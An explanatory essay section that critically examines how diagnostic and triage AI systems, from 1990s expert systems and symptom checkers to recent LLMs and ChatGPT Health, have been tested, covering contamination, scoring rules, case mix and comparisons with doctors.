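*First, do NOHARM* (2025) shows what severe contamination looks like. The researchers had released 30% of their test cases and kept the rest private. They then deliberately built two contaminated systems, one with the released cases and answers in its prompt and the other trained further on them. Both scored almost perfectly on the released cases and clearly worse on the private ones. Brodeur and colleagues found nothing like that, so o1-preview probably had not memorized most of the answers. Their check could easily have missed a modest advantage from having read some of the cases, and the surest way to rule that out is to use unpublished cases.

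### Good final diagnoses and failed differentials

Rao, Esmail and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks*, reached a much gloomier conclusion about models newer than o1-preview. They tested 21 models, including GPT-5, Grok 4 and Gemini 3.0 Pro, on 29 teaching cases from the MSD Manual, a medical reference that is free online. They presented each case in stages and asked about the differential diagnosis, tests, final diagnosis and treatment. HealthDay (2026) reported that every model failed more than 80% of the differential-diagnosis questions but less than 40% of the final-diagnosis questions.

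The scoring accounts for much of that contrast. The model had to select every option that applied, and an answer passed only if it included all the correct options and no incorrect ones. This gave the model far more chances to make a mistake than a question with one clear answer would. Suppose a question lists ten diseases and a model judges each one correctly 85% of the time. If its mistakes are independent, it gets all ten right, and so passes, only about 20% of the time (0.85¹⁰).

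Rao and colleagues also reported average accuracy, which appears to give partial credit. The models scored between 81% and 90% overall, and in a regression analysis they scored about 21 points lower on differential-diagnosis questions than on final-diagnosis questions. That is a substantial weakness, but much less severe than failing four times out of five. Mass General Brigham's press release, *AI Remains Lacking in Clinical Reasoning Abilities*, contrasted more than 90% success on final diagnoses with more than 80% failure on differentials. It seems to have taken the first figure from average accuracy and the second from the stricter measure.

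The study's main score, PrIME-LLM, adds less than it seems to. Rao and colleagues plotted each model's accuracy in five domains as the corners of a pentagon, then divided the pentagon's area by that of a perfect one. They wanted to reward balanced ability, and noted that the score separated the models more widely than accuracy did. Most of that extra separation arises because area grows with the square of length. A model with 81% accuracy in every domain would score 0.81², or 0.66, and one with 90% would score 0.81. The actual scores ran from 0.64 to 0.78. PrIME-LLM and accuracy also ranked the models almost identically.

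Some of the other choices probably lowered the scores. Rao and colleagues turned reasoning off in the models where it was optional. One medical student marked each answer, with no second marker to catch mistakes. The answer key also treats one differential diagnosis as correct, though doctors could reasonably disagree about whether to include an unlikely disease.

The largest gap is that no clinician answered these questions. Rao and colleagues wrote that clinicians keep several possibilities open while LLMs settle on one too soon, but doctors might also fail most of the questions under the all-or-nothing rule. When two doctors and o1 did the same early task in the Boston emergency room experiment, o1 did better than both doctors.

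Buckley and colleagues give better evidence that models struggle early in a case. They divided 377 case conferences into successive events, about eight per case, and asked for a differential diagnosis after each. They did not use an all-or-nothing rule. After the first event, o3 listed the correct disease in only 27% of cases, and by the fifth this had risen by 28 percentage points. However, they did not report doctors' scores at each event, so the low early score may only reflect how little anyone could know at that point.

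### What solved cases leave out

In a published case conference, the diagnosis is already known and the writer has chosen which facts to include. McDuff and colleagues pointed out that the published text contains enough clues for a specialist to reach the diagnosis, and that no such summary exists when a patient first arrives. Even a normal finding can be a clue, because "no enlarged lymph nodes" shows that a doctor thought to check for them. When Buckley and colleagues removed the normal findings, the share of cases with the correct disease ranked first fell by only 2 or 3 percentage points. This kind of hint seems to matter little, but the remaining abnormal findings were still ones that a doctor had already discovered and written down.

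Published cases also put what doctors saw and heard into words. AMIE received only the main text of each case, which put it at a disadvantage against doctors who also had the images and tables. But the text sometimes described the scans and laboratory results, so another doctor had already done part of the interpretation. When Buckley and colleagues tested CaBot on medical images, it scored 79% on dermatology and 76% on microscope images of tissue, but only 58 to 67% on radiology.

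Buckley and colleagues gave CaBot, now running on GPT-5.4, the letters referring 72 patients to the Undiagnosed Diseases Network, an American research programme for people with unexplained illnesses. CaBot named the specific disease or gene in 46 cases, or 64%. But only 26 of the 72 patients had received a diagnosis through the network's evaluation. For the others, the answer counted as correct was the specialists' best hypothesis. Some letters also mentioned the disease. In a set of 26 letters that did not, CaBot named it in eight.

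Case conferences leave out healthy people. Nori and colleagues acknowledged that none of their 304 patients was well or had a harmless complaint, so they could not measure how often MAI-DxO would diagnose a disease in someone who had none. INTERNIST-1's wrong diagnoses don't show this either, because they also came from seriously ill patients. A system that always suggests something rare and serious will often be right on such cases, but in a general practice it would refer many people with ordinary headaches for brain scans.

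## Tests on cases kept out of print

A language model cannot learn the answers to unpublished test cases from a journal. Two sets of such cases survive from the 1990s, one with 105 cases and the other with 36. Researchers wrote both sets from real patients' records to test expert systems, and other researchers have since given cases from both to language models.

### Four programs on 105 hard cases

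In 1994 Eta Berner and colleagues published a trial of four commercial programs: DXplain, QMR, Iliad and Meditel. Iliad and Meditel used Bayes' rule, as the Leeds program had. Ten expert clinicians wrote up 105 difficult cases and listed the diagnoses a doctor could reasonably consider for each patient. The testers entered every case into each program and compared the program's diagnoses with the experts'.

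An invented case shows what they measured. A man has had a fever for weeks and is losing weight, and his doctor hears a new heart murmur. He turns out to have endocarditis, an infection of the heart valves. The experts list five reasonable diagnoses: endocarditis, lymphoma, tuberculosis, kidney cancer and giant cell arteritis, an inflammation of the arteries. The program lists ten, including the first three on the experts' list. A fourth is atrial myxoma, a tumour inside the heart, which the experts had not thought of but accept as reasonable. They reject the other six.

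| Measure | What it counts | Invented case | 1994 results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnosis | Whether the patient's disease is anywhere on the program's list | Yes | 52 to 71% of cases |
| Comprehensiveness | Share of the experts' list that the program also names | 3 of 5 (60%) | Less than half |
| Relevance | Share of the program's suggestions that experts find reasonable | 4 of 10 (40%) | 19 to 37% |
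| Additional diagnoses | Reasonable suggestions that the experts had missed | 1 | About 2 per case |

A program can raise one of these scores in a way that lowers another. If the program in the example had listed only endocarditis, its relevance would have been 100% and its comprehensiveness 20%. None of the four programs did best on every measure.

Low relevance made the programs tiring to use. Riches, Panagioti and colleagues (2016), in *The Effectiveness of Electronic Differential Diagnoses (DDX) Generators*, reviewed other studies in which Meditel's lists averaged more than 40 diagnoses and QMR's averaged 48.5. At 25% relevance, a list of 48 includes 36 diseases that experts would not consider, and a doctor has to find the two useful additions among the other 12. Reading only the top of the list did not solve the problem, because the programs' first five or ten suggestions included the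 correct disease in only about 35 to 45% of cases, and 25 to 35% of those suggestions were relevant, according to *A Learning Health Care System Using Computer-Aided Diagnosis*.

In *Relationships Among Performance Scores of Four Diagnostic Decision Support Systems*, Berner, Jackson and Algina (1996) went back to the same 105 cases and found that whether a program named the correct disease was unrelated to how many diseases it listed. This is surprising, because a longer list has more chances to be right. One possible explanation is that a program lists many diseases when the patient's findings are vague, and those cases are also the hardest.

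The INTERNIST-1 trial left out patients whose diseases the program did not cover. The 1994 trial included such patients, so the programs' rates on the diseases they covered must have been higher than the overall 52 to 71%.

Riches and colleagues give results for 63 of the cases, probably those whose diagnoses all four programs covered. Relevance on these cases ranged from 21 to 46%, slightly better than on the full set. Comprehensiveness was 39% for Meditel, 38% for DXplain, 30% for QMR and 27% for Iliad, so every program still missed more than 60% of the diagnoses the experts thought worth considering.

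### Six of the cases, three decades later

The cases stayed unpublished so that later researchers could use them. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) used six of them in a trial of whether GPT-4 helps doctors, and also gave the six to GPT-4 alone. Brodeur and colleagues later gave the same six to o1-preview.

Four doctors on Goh's team each read at least 50 of the 105 cases and agreed on which to use. They avoided simple cases and extremely rare diseases, and chose six because nobody in a pilot test had finished more than six in an hour. They also updated the laboratory reporting and replaced some telltale terms with plain descriptions, such as "purple, red, lacy rash" for "livedo reticularis".

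Each answer had to give three possible diagnoses with evidence for and against each, a final diagnosis, and up to three next steps. The evidence was worth up to 12 points and the final diagnosis only 2. A high score therefore mainly reflects good written reasoning and does not show what share of patients were diagnosed correctly.

o1-preview's median score was 97%, compared with 92% for GPT-4 and 74% for doctors using their usual references. Brodeur and colleagues estimated o1-preview's lead over these doctors at 20.2 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.4 to 40.9 (p = 0.055). The lead was large but just missed statistical significance.

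GPT-4's lead over the same doctors was smaller, at 16 points, but statistically significant, with a confidence interval from 2 to 30. GPT-4 had answered each case three times, which may have made its average steadier. But repeating the same six cases cannot show how a model would do on other cases.

The grading also differed. Goh and colleagues mixed GPT-4's answers with the doctors' answers and had graders mark them all blind. Brodeur's team scored o1-preview's answers later and compared them with the doctors' old scores. Their two graders agreed only moderately (kappa 0.42), although kappa is often low when nearly every answer earns high marks.

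The six cases show that both models could reason well about difficult patients they were unlikely to have read about, but six is too few to rank the models. o1-preview's true lead over GPT-4 could be anywhere from −19 to 28 points. A better model would also have little room to improve on a score of 97%.

If most of the uncertainty comes from differences between cases, using all 105 cases instead of six would cut the margin of error on o1-preview's lead over doctors from about 21 points to about 5. An LLM could answer all 105 in an afternoon, but a doctor working at the pilot's fastest pace would need more than 17 hours, so testers would have to divide the cases among many doctors.

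### DXplain against GPT-4 and Gemini

*Dedicated AI Expert System vs Generative AI With Large Language Model* (Feldman, Hoffer and colleagues, 2025) compared an expert system with LLMs on the 36 cases that Friedman (1999) had used in a trial of Iliad and QMR at three academic medical centres. Definitive tests, later follow-up or an autopsy had established each diagnosis, and the case writers had removed any details that would give it away.

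GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 read the cases as written, but people had to turn each case into separate findings for DXplain. Six doctors from outside the DXplain team marked findings in the text, with three doctors assigned to each case. Feldman's team kept only the findings that at least two of the three had marked. Two members of that team, who did not know the diagnoses, then translated these findings into DXplain's vocabulary.

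The doctors marked every finding and noted which ones they thought were relevant to the diagnosis. They nearly always agreed on what counted as a finding, but disagreed widely about which findings were relevant. In a sample of the cases, half of the findings marked as relevant had been chosen by only one of the three doctors.

Feldman's team ran each version with and without laboratory results, and counted how often the correct disease appeared among the first 25 diagnoses:

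| | DXplain, all findings | DXplain, relevant findings | GPT-4 | Gemini 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No laboratory results, top 25 | 20 (56%) | 18 (50%) | 15 (42%) | 14 (39%) |
| No laboratory results, top 5 | 10 (28%) | 10 (28%) | 7 (19%) | 10 (28%) |
| With laboratory results, top 25 | 26 (72%) | 23 (64%) | 23 (64%) | 21 (58%) |
| With laboratory results, top 5 | 14 (39%) | 14 (39%) | 13 (36%) | 8 (22%) |

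The hospital group Mass General Brigham announced the result in a press release titled *Traditional Diagnostic Decision Support Systems Outperform Generative AI for Diagnosing Disease*, though it noted in the text that the differences were not statistically significant. Across all versions of the cases, DXplain found seven diseases that GPT-4 missed, and GPT-4 found four that DXplain missed. Tossing a coin 11 times would give a split at least that uneven more than half the time.

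DXplain's lead also depended on giving it every finding. Feldman and colleagues wrote that doctors currently enter only the findings they consider relevant. When DXplain had only those findings and the relevant laboratory results, it tied with GPT-4 at 23. The result with all the findings shows how the program might perform if a hospital's computer sent it the whole record.

The laboratory that ran the comparison also develops DXplain. It took sensible precautions, such as having outside doctors pick the findings, using translators who did not know the diagnoses, and having the case authors list acceptable names for each disease. But people who know DXplain's vocabulary well probably enter cases better than an ordinary doctor would. The team also chose the prompt for the LLMs, which asked for at least 25 diagnoses. It did not assess how many suggestions were reasonable, so the comparison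 has no counterpart to the 1994 trial's relevance score, the measure on which long lists had looked worst.

### The same cases with a different prompt

The prompt may have mattered more than the choice of system. Rutledge gave GPT-4 the same 36 cases through ChatGPT in January 2024, two months before Feldman's team tested it (*Diagnostic accuracy of GPT-4 on common clinical scenarios and challenging cases*). He asked for the most likely diagnosis and all other likely ones, but did not require 25 diagnoses. GPT-4 had the correct disease among its first six in 22 cases (61%).

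Feldman and colleagues thought this fitted well with their own figure of 64%, but theirs was for the first 25 diagnoses. They also scored each correct disease by rank, giving 5 points for a place in the top five, 4 for sixth to tenth, and so on down to 1. GPT-4 earned 91 points with laboratory results. It ranked 13 correct diseases in the top five, which earned 65 points and left 26 for the other ten. At most five of those ten diseases can have earned 4 points, because the rest earned at least 1 each. GPT-4 therefore had at most 18 correct diseases in its top ten, compared with 22 in its top six when Rutledge tested it.

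DXplain scored 105 points, so by the same arithmetic it had the correct disease in its top ten in at most 21 cases. GPT-4 did better in Rutledge's test, with a shorter list. This does not prove that GPT-4 was the better system, because Rutledge did not describe how he decided whether a diagnosis matched, and he may have been more lenient. But GPT-4's results in the two tests differed by more than the three cases that separated it from DXplain in Feldman's trial.

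Rutledge could also compare GPT-4 with doctors, because Friedman's trial had recorded how often doctors included the correct disease in their first six diagnoses. Residents did so in 44% of cases and faculty in 49%. GPT-4's lead was significant over the residents but not over the faculty.

A small study of a different expert system also favoured GPT-4. *Use of GPT-4 to Analyze Medical Records of Patients With Extensive Investigations* compared GPT-4 with clinicians and with Isabel, a long-marketed diagnosis program, on the records of six older patients whose diagnoses had been delayed. GPT-4's first choice was right for four patients, the clinicians' for two and Isabel's for none. GPT-4 listed the right diagnosis somewhere among its suggestions for five patients, and Isabel did so for two.

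All these results are for old models. o1-preview came out six months after Feldman's team ran its tests and did clearly better than GPT-4 on published case conferences, so DXplain would probably not keep its small lead against current models. Rao and colleagues' larger comparison in 2026 included 21 LLMs but no expert system, so it cannot show whether DXplain would still lead.

### Repairing DXplain and joining it to an LLM

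DXplain's knowledge base contained all 36 diagnoses, so gaps in coverage cannot explain the nine it missed in every version. Feldman and colleagues traced some of these misses to particular entries. The profile of cryoglobulinemia, a disorder of abnormal blood proteins, did not list a protein that the patient had. For a patient with aortic dissection, a tear in the wall of the body's main artery, the program gave too much weight to the three-week duration of the chest pain.

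Other misses were harder to fix. Some patients had a rare disease but only common findings such as fever and anaemia, and DXplain gives priority to common diseases when the evidence is vague. One patient with bleeding around the brain had none of the classic findings, and according to the notes, a scan had shown no bleeding.

The developers can correct DXplain's entries for cryoglobulinemia and aortic dissection, which would make it better for patients. But the corrections would also contaminate those cases as a test of DXplain, even if the cases were never published.

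Feldman and colleagues suggested using LLMs to find such errors by asking a model to justify a correct diagnosis that DXplain had missed. DXplain could also suggest diseases for an LLM to reconsider. Together, the two LLMs found six of the nine diseases that DXplain missed, which brought the total for all three systems to 33 of the 36 (92%). No combination of these lists could have found more. A doctor reading all three lists might have to consider up to 75 suggestions for each version of a case, and nobody in the study had to pick the right one.

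An LLM could also translate cases into a diagnostic program's vocabulary. Riches and colleagues reported that entering and running a case took about half an hour with DXplain in one older study and up to four hours with QMR in another. In preliminary work by Feldman's team, an LLM extracts the findings from a patient's notes and maps them to DXplain's terms. The team considers this method reliable but has not reported how accurate DXplain's diagnoses are when an LLM enters the findings. If the LLM misses a symptom, DXplain will work from an incomplete case, as it would if a doctor had missed it.

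### How long cases stay secret

Cases are hard to keep secret once several groups share them. Feldman and colleagues believed that nobody had published any of the 36 cases, and neither internet searches nor questions to LLMs turned any up. But Rutledge noted that two had appeared as examples in the supplement to a 2022 journal article. Even if GPT-4 got both right because it had memorized them, leaving them out would lower its score with laboratory results only from 64% to 62%.

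Testing a model can itself expose the cases. Rutledge entered the full text of all 36 cases into a consumer chatbot, and a company that trains on its users' conversations could use them to train its next model. His prompt did not contain the diagnoses, which limits the damage. Goh and colleagues also printed a representative case in their supplement in October 2024. That was too late to affect o1-preview, which was already out, but newer models may have been trained on it.

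Secrecy can also affect a score less than it seems to. Rutledge tested GPT-4 on 45 short vignettes that anyone can find online, and its top three diagnoses included the correct disease every time, compared with 61% of the time on the unpublished cases. He thought the vignettes were almost certainly in its training text. But they also describe much more common conditions, and doctors, who had presumably not memorized them, scored 84% on them, while the faculty scored 49% on the unpublished set. Easier cases could therefore explain most of the gap between GPT-4's two scores.

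Secrecy also makes a test harder to check. Readers of Feldman's paper cannot check whether a case's diagnosis still holds or whether a doctor today would order a test that did not exist in the 1990s. They have to trust the few researchers who hold the cases, and they need those researchers' permission to repeat the work, as Rutledge did. One compromise is to publish some cases as examples and keep the rest private, as *First, do NOHARM* did. Critics can then judge the kind of case and the scoring, and the private cases remain usable until someone leaks them or a developer tunes a system on them.

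## Triage tests of symptom checkers and health chatbots

Someone at home with a painful calf has to decide whether to go to hospital now, see a doctor this week or wait. People who test tools for the public therefore score triage as well as diagnosis. They usually use vignettes, which describe invented patients, so that bad advice doesn't harm anyone.

### How a vignette test works

Many vignettes come from teaching material. *Importance of Patient History in Artificial Intelligence–Assisted Medical Diagnosis* traces the 45 vignettes in the best-known test to materials for training health professionals and to a medical website. Vignettes like these tend to include facts a doctor would have asked about but a worried person might never mention. *Evaluating digital triage symptom checker with historical triage-related adverse events* instead used the cases of real patients who had been triaged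 wrongly. The symptom checker in that study triaged 91% of them correctly.

Testers also need a correct answer for each vignette. For *What is the suitability of clinical vignettes*, three independent GPs judged how urgent each of 139 vignettes was, although the Royal College of General Practitioners had already supplied answers with them.

Next, someone has to enter the cases into the app. A doctor may recognize the disease and answer the app's questions to fit it. In *Accuracy of online symptom checkers and the potential impact on service utilisation*, Ceney, Tolond and colleagues (2021) therefore gave the job to a researcher with no clinical background. Apps also ask for facts that the vignette leaves out. In *Triage Accuracy of Symptom Checker Apps*, Schmieding, Kopka and colleagues (2022) had two physicians add likely details beforehand, such as when the main complaint began.

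When a reply gives different advice for different diagnoses, it may be unclear which advice to score. Testers have sometimes scored the most urgent advice and sometimes the advice for the first diagnosis listed. Suppose a patient has a blood clot, and the app lists a muscle strain first, with advice to rest at home, and a blood clot second, with advice to go to hospital. The app passes if testers score the most urgent advice and fails if they score the advice for the first diagnosis.

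Under-triage, or advising less urgent care than the patient needs, can kill someone, while over-triage wastes patients' time and fills emergency departments. Suppose 100 people report the same chest pain and three of them are having a heart attack. Sending everyone to hospital causes 97 unnecessary visits, while sending nobody misses three heart attacks. If a missed heart attack is as bad as 100 unnecessary visits, sending everyone is much better (the harm of 97 unnecessary visits against 300). If it is only as bad as 20, sending nobody is better (60 against 97). Accuracy counts both kinds of error equally, so an app that told all 100 to stay at home would score 97%.

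### The 2015 audit

Semigran, Linder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluation of symptom checkers for self diagnosis and triage*, tested 23 free symptom checkers on 45 vignettes, 15 at each of three levels of urgency. The checkers put the correct disease first in 34% of attempts and listed it among their first 20 suggestions in 58%. Their triage advice was right in 57% of 532 attempts:

| Care the patient needed | Example | Correct advice |
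|---|---|---|
| Emergency care | Blood clot in the lung | 80% |
| Non-emergency care | Middle-ear infection | 55% |
| Self-care | Viral cold | 33% |

Semigran and colleagues concluded that the checkers were generally too cautious. Some never recommended self-care, and one, iTriage, recommended emergency care every time. An app that does this scores 100% on the 15 emergencies but only 33% overall, because it gets every other case wrong. That was the lowest overall score of any checker in the audit.

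The overall 57% also depends on having equal numbers of vignettes at each triage level. In a hypothetical population where 5% of users had an emergency, 35% needed an ordinary appointment and 60% could stay at home, the same checkers would be right only 43% of the time.

The audit did not compare the checkers with people, but other studies soon did. According to *Digital and online symptom checkers and health assessment/triage services*, the same researchers compared the checkers with physicians on 43 vignettes, and the physicians put the correct diagnosis first 72.1% of the time. For triage, the more useful comparison is with the people who might use the apps. In *Benchmarking Triage Capability of Symptom Checkers Against That of Medical Laypersons*, 91 American adults without medical training triaged the 45 vignettes correctly 60.9% of the time, compared with 58% for the 15 checkers that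 gave triage advice.

### The same vignettes in 2020

Schmieding and colleagues tested 22 symptom checkers in 2020 on the same 45 vignettes used in 2015. Median accuracy was similar, at 55.8% compared with 59.1%, but the errors had changed in a way that could endanger patients. Among the apps that could recommend self-care, over-triage was almost three times as common as under-triage in 2015, but the two were about equally common by 2020. The apps missed more than 40% of emergencies, about twice the 2015 rate of 21%.

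Five of the eight apps included in both audits improved, so individual apps had not necessarily got worse. Schmieding and colleagues also scored the advice for an app's first diagnosis, whereas Semigran and colleagues had scored the most urgent advice. This change could only have made an app's advice look less urgent, but it affected just three apps.

Schmieding and colleagues then split triage into two decisions, whether someone needs emergency care and whether self-care is enough. Few apps beat lay people on either decision, and none beat them on both.

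### Babylon's claim to match doctors

In the summer of 2018 Babylon Health, a company that provided GP services to NHS patients, claimed that its AI's diagnostic ability was "on-par with human doctors". Razzaki, Baker and colleagues (2018), most of whom worked for Babylon, described the test behind the claim in *A comparative study of artificial intelligence and human doctors*.

The program descended from the expert systems. Medical experts had specified which diseases were linked to which symptoms and estimated how often each disease causes each symptom. The program chose its triage advice by weighing the likelihood of each disease against the harm each possible decision could do, as in the chest-pain example, with a penalty for over-triage. Fixed rules replaced this calculation when a patient had certain dangerous combinations of symptoms.

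Independent doctors wrote 100 vignettes, and GPs played the patients. The GPs began with the main complaint and gave some of the facts only if asked directly, so the test also measured how well Babylon's program and the doctors it was compared with took a history. Seven doctors were tested on between 47 and 78 cases each, and the program was tested on all 100. A senior physician judged the lists of diagnoses without knowing which came from the program. The doctors had to pick their diagnoses from the program's list of conditions so that the physician could not use the choice of terms to identify the source.

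The judge also set the least and most urgent advice that would be acceptable for each vignette. Razzaki and colleagues called advice safe if it was at least as urgent as the minimum, and appropriate if it was within the range. Subtracting one from the other gives the share of advice that was too cautious:

| | Babylon | Average of the doctors |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 97.0% | 93.1% |
| Appropriate | 90.0% | 90.5% |
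| Too cautious | 7.0% | 2.6% |
| Named the vignette's disease | 80.0% | 83.9% |

Babylon gave unsafe advice to about four fewer patients in every 100 than the doctors did, and overcautious advice to about four more. That may be a good tradeoff for a tool used by the public, but it does not show that Babylon was better than the doctors at judging urgency.

The result also depended on who set the acceptable range. Three of Babylon's own GPs repeated the exercise. Under the first GP's ranges, Babylon's advice was appropriate in 74.0% of cases and the doctors' in 83.5%. Under the second GP's ranges, Babylon scored higher than the doctors, with 75.0% to their 71.5%.

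In November 2018 *The Lancet* published a response by Fraser, Coiera and Wong, *Safety of patient-facing digital symptom checkers* (2018). Management in Practice reported that they commended Babylon for describing its system and tests in fair detail. But they found no "convincing evidence" that the program could outperform doctors, according to Digital Health's *Review says Babylon's AI claims lack 'convincing evidence'* (2018).

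Babylon's own paper supports their doubts. Every vignette described a disease the program covered, so the test had the same weakness as the INTERNIST-1 trial. It also left out children, pregnancy and skin conditions. Six of the seven doctors named the vignette's disease more often than the program did. The seventh, who saw the most patients, named it only 64.1% of the time, which lowered the doctors' average. Some of the GPs who played patients worked for Babylon, although none had helped develop the model. Razzaki and colleagues acknowledged that their results did not directly show how accurate or safe the program would be in real use.

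### The ChatGPT Health test

Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, tested OpenAI's health tool for consumers within days of its launch. They wrote 30 scenarios from 21 fields of medicine, each in two versions. One gave only symptoms and history, and the other added objective data, such as vital signs and laboratory results. They entered each of the 60 vignettes in 16 variations, which produced 960 answers. The variations changed the patient's race and gender, whether friends or family had played down the symptoms, and whether the patient had trouble getting care.

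Three physicians on the research team set the correct urgency from clinical guidelines. They first worked independently and agreed closely (kappa 0.90). For half of the vignettes they accepted either of two neighbouring levels. The other half had a single correct answer:

| Care the patient needed | Vignettes | Correct | Over-triaged | Under-triaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay at home | 8 | 35.2% | 64.8% | – |
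| Doctor in the next few weeks | 8 | 93.0% | 0.8% | 6.2% |
| Doctor within 24–48 hours | 10 | 76.9% | 21.9% | 1.2% |
| Emergency department now | 4 | 48.4% | – | 51.6% |

The 35% and 48% in the paper's abstract are the shares that ChatGPT Health got right, but they come just after the word "failures", so readers could easily take them for error rates. epocrates' *ChatGPT under-triages high‑risk emergencies in structured evaluation* (2026) made this mistake, while AAFP's *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short* correctly reported the error rates as 65% and 52%.

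On the vignettes with two acceptable triage levels, reassurance from friends or family made the tool more likely to change its advice (13.3% of answers, against 3.3% without reassurance). Of the 40 changes, 21 were towards less urgent care, so this is weak evidence that reassurance shifted the advice in one direction. In another test, a banner linking to a suicide crisis line appeared for only four of 14 vignettes about suicidal thoughts, and severity did not explain which four.

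The tool's stated confidence did not predict whether its advice was right once Ramaswamy and colleagues adjusted for how hard each vignette was. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) found the same problem with the most dangerous errors. The chatbots stated high confidence in all 23 answers that under-triaged an emergency.

### Two scenarios behind the headline

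The 52% comes from four vignettes, two versions each of two scenarios. In one scenario the patient has a worsening asthma attack, and in the other the patient has diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acids in the blood.

| Scenario | Missed with objective data | Missed without |
|---|---|---|
| Asthma attack | 13 of 16 | 15 of 16 |
| Diabetic ketoacidosis | 5 of 16 | 0 of 16 |

Asthma accounts for 28 of the 33 misses. The reported miss rate would have been 8% if the team had replaced asthma with a scenario that the tool always got right, and 88% if they had replaced ketoacidosis with another scenario as hard as the asthma one.

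The 16 variations of a vignette describe the same illness, and a model that misjudges it once will probably misjudge it again. The margin of error on the 52% is therefore probably wider than the roughly 12 points either way that 64 independent emergencies would give. The repeats show how consistently ChatGPT Health handled this asthma attack, but little about how it handles other emergencies. One of the paper's reviewers similarly objected that 960 answers were not 960 real tests if the variations hardly affected the advice.

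After a reviewer questioned the small number of emergencies, the team tested four textbook ones: stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and a tear in the aorta. ChatGPT Health got all 128 answers right. Adding these to the original 64 lowers the under-triage rate to 17%. Ramaswamy and colleagues kept the two groups separate because they think the tool recognizes classic emergencies but fails when the danger comes from how an illness is likely to progress. The asthma case fits that explanation, but establishing it would take many more scenarios.

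The asthma patient had been wheezing for 12 hours despite using an inhaler four times. In the version with objective data, carbon dioxide was also building up in the blood, which Ramaswamy and colleagues interpreted as a sign of impending respiratory failure. ChatGPT Health described the patient's ability to speak in full sentences as reassuring.

Ramaswamy and colleagues argued that real users would probably get no better results, because their descriptions would be less complete than the vignettes. Their ketoacidosis results are evidence against this, because the tool sent the patient to the emergency department every time when it had only symptoms and history, but missed the emergency five times when it also had the laboratory results.

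### Changing how the model answers

The prompt required ChatGPT Health to choose one of four letters, even if it would normally have asked a question first. Healthcare Brew (2026) reported that OpenAI spokesperson Brianna Bower called the study "a misleading reflection of its performance in real-world scenarios". A spokesperson told Medical Economics that the company had designed the tool for conversations in which patients answer follow-up questions.

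Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) tested part of this objection in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*. The team included Enrico Coiera, who had co-written the *Lancet* letter about Babylon. They gave the 60 vignettes to six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They could not test ChatGPT Health because it was not available in their region.

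They used the original wording and a rewrite in a patient's own style, and asked for either a letter or an ordinary written answer. Two language models then converted the written answers into letters.

| Wording | Form of answer | Correct, all 60 vignettes | Under-triaged, 4 emergency vignettes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Letter | 81.8% | 16.7% |
| Original | Written | 80.6% | 35.4% |
| Patient's style | Letter | 84.4% | 20.8% |
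| Patient's style | Written | 78.7% | 50.0% |

The answer format clearly affects the results, but the emergency results got worse when models no longer had to choose a letter. An earlier experiment by the same team, with a different asthma vignette, found the opposite. Gemini 3.1 Pro never sent that patient to the emergency department when it had to choose a letter, and always did when it could write freely.

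Much of the 50% comes from graders having to fit written advice into a four-level scale. Every under-triaged answer in that group told the patient to get care the same day. For ketoacidosis without laboratory results, the models typically advised checking glucose and ketones at once and going to the emergency department if the readings were high or the patient could not check. The scale had no level between "now" and "within 24–48 hours", so the graders often chose "within 24–48 hours". Babylon's scale had six levels, including a GP visit within six hours.

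The asthma result held up better. Without objective data, most answers in all four formats recommended less urgent care than the emergency department. It is less certain that these answers were wrong, because a clinician who reviewed a sample of them for Fraile Navarro and colleagues did not think the asthma patient had to go to the emergency department immediately.

These results do not show that the six models are safer than ChatGPT Health. Fraile Navarro and colleagues used only the basic variation of each vignette, and on those ChatGPT Health had missed 25% of emergencies. The six models' 16.7% should be compared with that figure, and one answer per vignette is very little evidence.

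Nobody replied to the models' questions, either. Of the patient-style written answers, 60% made advice to seek more urgent care depend on information the model did not have, and 37% asked the patient at least one question. Fraile Navarro and colleagues consider a test with scripted replies the most important experiment still missing. *ELICITED* (2026) comes closer to a real conversation by having each model interview the same simulated patient. The same separate reader then judges the urgency for every model from what its interview uncovers. This can show whether a model asks useful questions, but not what ChatGPT Health would have advised after questioning the asthma patient.

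### Comparators, case mix and versions

No doctor, nurse or lay person answered the ChatGPT Health vignettes, so nobody knows how many would also have told the asthma patient to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. The 2015 audit also lacked a human comparison until other people tried its vignettes. Someone could do the same for ChatGPT Health, because Ramaswamy and colleagues released their vignettes. Babylon's test had faults, but doctors did the same task as the program, and the program had to ask for information.

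ChatGPT Health's 48% on emergencies also can't be fairly compared with the 2015 symptom checkers' 80%, because the older figure covers 15 different emergencies and the newer one covers two. Including the four textbook emergencies raises ChatGPT Health's figure to 83%, but that comparison is no fairer, since the two sets of cases may differ in difficulty.

The mix of cases affects overall accuracy just as much. In *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology*, six models averaged 89% on 50 vignettes, half of which were emergencies. A program that always answered "emergency department" would have scored 50% on that set, but 13% on the 30 ChatGPT Health vignettes with a single correct answer.

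The tools also change faster than researchers can publish. Ramaswamy and colleagues collected their main results on 9–11 January 2026 and logged the underlying model as a version of gpt-5-mini. OpenAI might have changed the model before they ran the textbook emergencies on 27 January. Later that year, OpenAI announced Health in ChatGPT, a space for sharing medical records, according to CBS News' *ChatGPT now has a space for sharing medical records. Should you?* (2026).

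Newer models still miss some urgent cases. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* tested models on questions about breathing problems. ChatGPT-5.5 under-triaged 4 of 50 high-risk cases (8%), Gemini 3.5 Flash under-triaged 8 (16%) and Grok 4.1 under-triaged 11 (22%). Because the questions were different, we can't tell from these figures whether OpenAI has fixed the weakness on asthma.

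Rerunning the same vignettes on each new version of a symptom checker would show how its performance changes. Schmieding and colleagues recommended building shared collections of vignettes so that independent testers could audit symptom checkers continuously. For LLMs, the testers would also have to keep some of the vignettes private.

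## Experiments with doctors and patients as users

Most of the tests so far scored advice that nobody had to act on. A program's score can't predict how well a person will do with its help, because the person may ignore good advice or drop a correct answer when the program suggests a wrong one. Researchers have measured these effects by giving people the same cases with and without a program.

### The Greek Oracle

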